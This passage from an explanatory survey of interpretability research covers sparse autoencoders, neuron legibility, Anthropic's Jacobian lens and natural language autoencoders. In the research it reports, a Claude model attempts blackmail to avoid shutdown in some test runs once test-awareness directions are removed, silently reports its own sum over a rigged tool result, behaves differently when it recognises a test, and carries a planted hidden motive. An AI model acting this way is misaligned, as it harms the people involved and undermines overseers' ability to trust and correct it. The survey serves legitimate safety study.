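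**Self-repair.** Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of language models and found that other parts partly made up for the loss. Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than backup mechanisms. Models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before the final readout. Removing a head's contribution often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything else, and this alone could restore up to 30 per cent of the head's direct effect. Some neurons also normally counteract a head and become less active when it is removed. The amount of repair varied a lot between prompts, so experiments that remove one part at a time can underestimate that part's effect by an amount that is hard to predict.

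### Simpler methods on practical tasks

An imperfect decomposition might still be useful. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this, in which the task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team trained some probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's raw activations and others on the features of sparse autoencoders. They then tested both on new prompts, including types absent from the training data.

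Probes on raw activations were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Those that combined several features could fit the training data well but did worse on unfamiliar prompts. This might be surprising, because a feature that represents harm in general should carry over to new cases. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. The team decided to work less on sparse autoencoders, though it still found them helpful for exploring data.

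AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, gave a similar result. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on Stanford University's website, mentions AxBench alongside the general criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

These comparisons somewhat favour the simpler methods, because they test for concepts chosen in advance. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples of harmful intent. Autoencoders need no labels, so they could reveal a concept that nobody thought of testing for. But this advantage matters little if an autoencoder's list of features is missing most of the relevant concepts, or if absorption has left gaps in the ones it includes.

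### Networks trained to be simpler

Another response is to change the network instead of the tools. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2025) describes a way to keep an artificial network's computations concentrated, as the need to save energy may do in a brain. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it difficult to spread a feature over many places.

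They trained these models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed level. The remaining circuits were on average about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The first MLP prepares for this mainly with two neurons, one that is active for any quotation mark and one that distinguishes double marks from single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the quoted text, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the next token. This circuit has 12 components and nine connections. The model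 could still do the task when the researchers deleted everything else, and failed when they deleted only the circuit. The circuit therefore passes both tests, which circuits in ordinary models rarely do.

Another circuit measured how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. A description that predicts a new failure is much more convincing than one that only fits the model's usual behavior.

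The paper estimates that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models with the same abilities. A developer who would normally spend $100 million on training would therefore need at least $10 billion. The paper also reports difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020. It describes preliminary work on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that the first could help explain the second. The results so far show that some of the tangle in ordinary networks is avoidable, but not that any developer could afford to avoid it in a leading model.

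### The claim that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire thinks researchers gave up on ordinary neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argues that they misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce. He now believes most neurons are legible even in models with trillions of weights.

Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron for cats and cars. After years of seeing the images that activate it, he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

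This matters because superposition puts unrelated things together when they rarely occur at the same time, which tells a reader almost nothing, whereas generalisation puts things together because they are alike in some way that is useful to the network. Cammarata thinks neurons often start with a narrow meaning and branch out from it, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

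He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in network design. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. In the new version, he reports, 99 to 100 per cent are easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the small ones didn't combine unrelated things in single neurons. Their neurons had broader meanings instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is probably his strongest evidence, since a shortage of neurons should cause superposition. But it comes from an image network that is tiny by current standards.

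For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Activations in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign of a neuron, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent aren't yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

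The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and different tests, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a better comparison. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. When Cammarata returned to that model with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. So better tools, or a more generous standard, account for most of the rise.

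The standard is flexible. Cammarata himself says that the number depends on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones include responses to other voyages and steam engines. That could count as three meanings or one, depending on how strict the judge is. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

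### Testing the descriptions

A better test is whether the description of a neuron predicts what the neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. This model sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Descriptions of the strong activations could therefore cover most of what these neurons contribute, although, as Bushnaq warned, a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training.

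Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually unrelated to the description. A harder test was to remove a neuron and replace its strong activations with values predicted token by token from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

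Researchers outside Goodfire have found supporting evidence by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next word. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

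*Part 2* compares neurons with other tools on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind had found for autoencoders. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and it didn't require training a second network.

The residual stream would still have superposition even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, all writing to a stream only 1,600 numbers wide, so the directions along which they write have to overlap, as in the example with three features. The new evidence is about whether neurons themselves are mixtures, and it doesn't cover attention. The four-number network of Gross and colleagues, for example, has no MLP neurons, so neuron descriptions couldn't explain any of its computation.

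### From legible neurons to a legible network

Large models also use a great many neurons at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss from the Goodfire paper as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within it. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

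| Model family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Reading a short description of every neuron that matters for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take more than three days at one description per second. The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model Goodfire measured keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent. Activity is still concentrated at these higher percentages, but in a big model it can still be far more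 than a person can follow.

Knowing what each neuron does is also not enough to know what neurons do together. Nanda gave the deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and important combinations could involve more than two neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Potts was speaking before the November papers, which tested parts of the claim. Hilton's figure is harder to assess because there is no agreed way to measure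 understanding as a percentage.

Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because they are talking about different things. Every transistor in the MOS 6502 chip has a simple, completely predictable function, so the chip is perfectly clean by Cammarata's standard, yet Jonas and Kording learned little by studying its transistors one at a time. If most neurons in a language model are legible, researchers now have something like a reliable parts list, but they still need to find the equivalents of the chip's gates and adders.

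Cammarata expects this to get easier as the work goes on. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits the others, and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that worry people most. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". A good test would be to predict how a model will behave on an unfamiliar task from many neuron descriptions together, whereas Tigges and colleagues score their descriptions one neuron at a time.

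## Turning internal states into words

A reader with descriptions of all 286,000 neurons that matter for one token may prefer a summary of the model's whole state at that point, even if the summary leaves out how the model got there. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods for producing such summaries. Natural language autoencoders, released in May, turn the residual stream at one text position into a few short paragraphs of English. The simpler Jacobian lens, released in July, turns it into a ranked list of words.

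### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can read a model's state partway through its computation by treating it as the final state. This method, called the logit lens, takes the table of weights that normally scores tokens after the last layer and applies it to the state at an earlier layer. It works well near the end of the network, but in earlier layers it often gives nonsense, because later layers would have changed the state before the model used the table.

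Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that allows for those changes. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. Here the first list is the stream after the last layer, and the second is the stream at some earlier layer ℓ. If the stream is 10,000 numbers wide, the table has 100 million entries. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages many such tables:

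J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t)

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last step:

readout = softmax(W · normalise(Jh))

W is the table that scores tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher sorts the vocabulary by probability and looks at the top few tokens.

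The averaging matters because one prompt shows only one use of a concept. In a question about legs, a pattern that stands for spiders might make "8" more likely, and in a horror story it might make "bite" more likely. Across 1,000 prompts, these context-specific effects should largely cancel out, leaving the pattern's general tendency to make the model produce the word "spider", now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call patterns with such a tendency verbalizable.

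Researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the word "spider" ranked near the top of the readout, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top in successively later layers. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and those from the last few mostly gave the next token.

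### Evidence that the words matter

A readout could reflect a computation that happens elsewhere without playing any part in it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts. They measured how far an activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this one, swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

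The "spider" direction might have contained a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of reasoning. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the animal before it computes the number of legs.

The same edit can also affect several computations. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for those of France. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. This was one of the more successful examples. Of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 worked, or 101 at double strength. Most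 failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap.

These directions account for little of the model's activity. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of them are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a real activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of its variance. This share depends on the limit of 25. The vocabulary has more entries than the stream has numbers, so with no limit the lens directions might reproduce almost any activation.

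A component's share of the variance may have little to do with how much it matters. The researchers recorded the model's activation for a concept and split it into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger remainder.

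The lens selects directions for their effect on output words, so they should be expected to affect what the model reports. Their effect on steps the model never writes down is better evidence that they carry silent reasoning. In another experiment that supports this conclusion, removing the ten strongest directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

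### What the lens leaves unread

Much of the remaining 90 per cent seems to handle grammar and bookkeeping, but some of it carries knowledge that affects what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model correctly broke lines at a consistent width, which requires keeping track of their length, but no number appeared in the readouts unless the researchers asked about the count.

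A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the information. Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space if training reinforced it until it became automatic.

Even the J-space is only partly readable. The lens has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear. The resulting list of words also lacks grammar, so "blackmail" at the top could mean that the model is considering blackmail, ruling it out or reading about it.

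Interventions can settle some of these questions. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. The readouts included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed "fake", "fictional" and related directions, it did so in 13. This is good evidence that recognising the test had contributed to the good behaviour, which the word list alone could not show. The model still declined in 167 runs, so recognising the test was not the only reason.

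The method is already improving. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that most pairs of positions add only noise to the average, and proposes keeping just the pairs with the strongest effects. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, mostly to discard the noisy ones. In their tests, it revealed intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original method.

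The "global workspace" in the title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels in the J-space, such as its limited capacity and the way many computations share its contents. They also stress the differences. For example, the brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas a transformer goes through its layers only once per token. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and how well the lens reads a model doesn't depend on the answer.

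### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words is a clumsy way to express something like "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write whole descriptions. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, along with a prompt asking it to describe the contents. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training reduces this loss:

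loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This resembles the loss of a sparse autoencoder, but a piece of text takes the place of the list of feature strengths. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

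The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early experiments the descriptions turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize the text leading up to each activation, and began by training both parts on these summaries. After this stage the NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions and penalized it for straying too far from its earlier style. After that, the NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80%.

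To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, the researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot, for which attribution graphs had shown Claude 3.5 Haiku planning the rhyme "rabbit". An NLA description of Claude Opus 4.6's internal state at the end of the first line also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's residual stream at the line break. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

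The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were strange, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit might also have worked just by making "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention any particular answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

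In the most practical success, NLA descriptions helped researchers find training examples whose prompts and replies were in different languages. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, or another foreign language, to prompts written entirely in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated some training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

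NLAs have also helped in a test where the correct answer was known. Without seeing the training data, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

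The verbalizer in this test was a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the hidden motive during the same training. It may have partly recalled the motive instead of reading it from the activation. The answer would still be useful to an investigator, but text produced from recall would not describe the model's state at that moment.

### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are plausible but false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model had read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description was right that the text was about somebody's real name, but it gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", then the surname as "Scott Gellell", and finally "Tracy Ellzell".

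Such errors are common. The descriptions are informative about the text as a whole but unreliable in their details. Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, using another model to split each description into claims and compare them with the source text. For every NLA, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the claims. Yet a model given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

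The 75 per cent figure probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. A claim that the model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word wasn't in the text yet, even if the claim were true. This explanation doesn't apply to the invented names, however.

A description full of errors can still be enough to rebuild an activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without giving a correct account of it, much as a number plate identifies a car without describing it. The reconstructor can learn that "his real last name is", followed by any unusual surname, usually goes with a certain region of activations. If the right name reduced the error only from 0.300 to 0.299, training would barely reward the verbalizer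 for getting it right.

Experiments support this explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a released reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The activation's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when one claim in the description was changed to something false, the original beat the altered version in only 60 per cent of 35 comparisons, which could easily be luck. The test also assumes that the original descriptions were true. Many NLA claims are false, so some of the originals may have been wrong too.

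Dingeto (2026) avoided this assumption in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* by measuring only whether the reconstruction depended on a claim. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA with a contrary one and ran the reconstructor again. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for about 2 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses claims that matter. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but hiding its main content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the gist.

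More training doesn't necessarily reduce confabulation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, though they had expected it to fall because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Directly rewarding accuracy is more promising. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which another model checked claims against the text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is harder to mark as false. The reward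 also covers only claims that can be checked against the text.

### Checking a description

Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for their themes rather than relying on individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims, such as that a text is about Korean historical records, are more often true than specific ones, such as that it mentions a particular king. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more often true. Users can easily check quotations and names because they have the text the model was reading.

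Auditors most want to know about the model's own reasoning, but an NLA's claims about that reasoning need to be checked against other evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and had used its own result. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and that the model later attended more to this earlier answer than to the tool's. An NLA is useful because it quickly produces a specific guess that researchers can then test with a slower method.

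Other evidence is more open to dispute. Anthropic found that NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of the ordinary conversations it sampled. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, these signs became less frequent or stayed about the same. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registered artificial wording would behave the same way. The experiments make it likely that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but the verbalizer's description of this as a belief that it is being tested is a stronger claim.

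Descriptions of activations can be tested against easier ways of getting the same information. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, questions such as what the native language of an English essay's writer was. For almost every wording of the questions, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text, so its activations contained knowledge that it couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still with the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work on predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, which is something people would want an explanation to help with. NLAs and several other methods were no better at this than the transcript alone.

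NLAs are also limited by the computation they require. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens for one layer. Users therefore usually choose which positions to describe, and may miss the one that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in the blackmail test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and found fewer signs of test awareness in the descriptions than in the model's written reasoning, where that awareness was sometimes explicit.

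### AI systems as readers

Large networks have too many parts for people to read, so researchers increasingly use other models to read them. The oldest version of this is automatic labelling, in which a model names a neuron or feature after the passages that activate it. Another model then uses the label to predict how active the neuron or feature will be on new text, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions. As Šekrst and Geld note, this method can't distinguish what a feature does from something that tends to occur alongside it. A feature for legal contracts might get the label "formal English" and score well until someone tests the label on formal English that isn't about law.

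Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations, such as what language the text is in. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made them by fine-tuning copies of a model on about a million examples. Training one for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. An oracle is more convenient than an NLA for someone who already knows what to ask, but the question also supplies a hint. If a researcher asks whether the model has classified the user as Russian, the oracle may give a plausible answer that doesn't depend on the activation.

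An oracle can also be accurate without revealing anything about how the model interpreted the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for specific concepts, where an oracle may fail to report something that is present in the activation, so an answer of "no" doesn't show that the concept is absent.

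On some tests, small changes in a question's wording also raised or lowered scores by about 10 per cent for the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained. One of these oracles, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Researchers can guard against some of these problems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the two options reversed, and averaged the results.

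Investigating agents choose their own questions. In the hidden-motive test, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a set of tools. It talked to the altered model, noticed an odd habit such as adding chocolate to recipes, read NLA descriptions of the reply, formed a theory and wrote a report. The NLA used copies of the altered model to describe and reconstruct the activations. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the report. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs.

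Related models filled nearly every role in this investigation, and they may share blind spots. If the verbalizer, the investigator and the grader all produced or accepted the same false explanation, their agreement would be weak evidence that it was true. The experiment avoids much of this problem because the researchers had planted the motive and knew the right answer, but auditors of a new model would not know the answer in advance.

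### Why the reconstructor is a poor proof checker

Mathematicians already rely on AI-written proofs that nobody has read, because a small checker rejects any wrong step. They can't rely on AI-written descriptions in the same way. The nearest equivalent to the checker in an NLA is the reconstructor, which is a large neural network trained together with the verbalizer whose descriptions it scores. It gives good scores to descriptions in which most of the details may be false.

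The joint training could in principle lead the two parts to develop a private code, in which a false phrase reliably stands for something else. Dingeto observed such codes in all five standard runs of a small artificial setting where he knew the true content of every activation. He detected them by replacing the reconstructor with a separately trained one that couldn't use the code. The released NLAs seem largely free of this problem. Denamganaï found that rewording descriptions barely affected reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got similar results when they translated descriptions into French.

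A smaller, separately trained reconstructor would help, but there would still be nothing to check the description against. A proof checker compares a proof with a formal statement that people can read, but nobody has an independent statement of what an activation means, since the description was supposed to provide it. The J-lens is easier to trust in one respect, because anyone with the model can recompute the table and get the same list of words. But this confirms only the arithmetic, and a person still has to decide what the words mean together.

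People can still check the consequences of a description without understanding the model that wrote it. They can look for a quotation in the source text, search the training data for a fault the description suggests, or edit an activation and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The discovery of the mismatched Russian training data would be just as convincing if it had started from a guess. This approach works for claims that lead to a test, but not for what the model left out of its description, since there is no claim to check.

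Dingeto proposes changing the model under study so that there is something to check against. An extra term in the training loss rewards the model for storing chosen facts in a form that a probe can detect. The probe is a single weighted sum, far simpler than a second language model. He tested this on a Pythia model with 160 million weights, using the presence of particular words as the chosen facts. Newly trained probes scored true claims higher than false ones in 96 per cent of comparisons, against 82 per cent without the extra term. The method is still far from being able to audit a leading model, and because somebody has to choose the facts beforehand, it would miss a motive that nobody had thought of.

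## How short a faithful explanation can be

A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation and still leaves things out. An explanation of a whole model that a person could hold in mind would have to leave out far more. There are several arguments that no such explanation could be faithful to a large network.

### The compression argument

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that people probably can't distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If they could, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

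A trillion weights of 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. A text of 20,000 words, which takes well over an hour to read, takes up about 120 kilobytes. The weights are nearly 17 million times as large as the text, and each word would have to account for 50 million of them. The weights are 2 billion times as large as a one-kilobyte paragraph.

Some models are small enough to be their own explanation. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace counts for one point, a raised level of the protein troponin for one, and being over 65 for half a point, while a clear cause outside the heart subtracts one. Patients with two points or more see a specialist the same day. Anyone can work out from these rules what would change a decision. But the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton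 argued in 2018 that simple rules can't recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, because if they could, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases, which a short explanation leaves out. For the four-number network of Gross and colleagues, the explanation "Attend to the larger numbers and copy them" takes about 40 bytes, while the network's 8,320 weights take 33 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A plain list of the roughly 13,000 inputs on which the network fails would take 39 kilobytes, more than the weights. Knowing that the order of the numbers hardly matters might reduce the list to a few kilobytes, since one entry could cover up to 24 inputs.

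The size of a file is a poor guide to the length of its shortest description, however. Within days of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, a team had cut it to less than a hundredth of its original length. An even more extreme case is AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. If its developers had fixed every random choice, the training program would regenerate all the weights exactly, and that program is much shorter than the weights. (For a language model, the description would also have to include the training text.)

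This short description of AlphaZero is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't help anyone understand why AlphaZero sacrifices a bishop. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. An explanation has to be both short and understandable, so it could be harder to find than a short description.

It is also impossible to prove that a particular model has no short description. Most 2-terabyte files have none, because there are far fewer short texts than long files, but trained weights are not a random file. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any fixed set of axioms has a length limit, and the axioms cannot prove that any file's shortest description is longer than that limit. For the usual axioms of mathematics, the limit is tiny compared with a terabyte. The compression argument is therefore a judgement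 about what is likely. It seems a good judgement about complete explanations, since an evening's reading is unlikely to let anyone predict everything a trillion-weight model does.

### Short answers and long lists

People rarely want a complete explanation, even of each other's behaviour. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, accepts that explanations lose more detail as models grow, because readers can absorb only a limited amount. But he gives the example of a child whose mother asks why he ate his brother's dessert. The child answers, "Because he stole a sausage from me first!" This leaves out his hunger, his upbringing and his neurons, but it is satisfactory because it explains what his mother wanted to know, which was why he had departed from the usual arrangement of one dessert each.

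Many of the successes of interpretability are similar. The claim that Claude was already representing the word "rabbit" at the line break explains how one line of verse ended, and the explanation would be just as short if the model were ten times as large. But such an explanation may not apply to even slightly different questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed responsible for a specific task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did worse at it.

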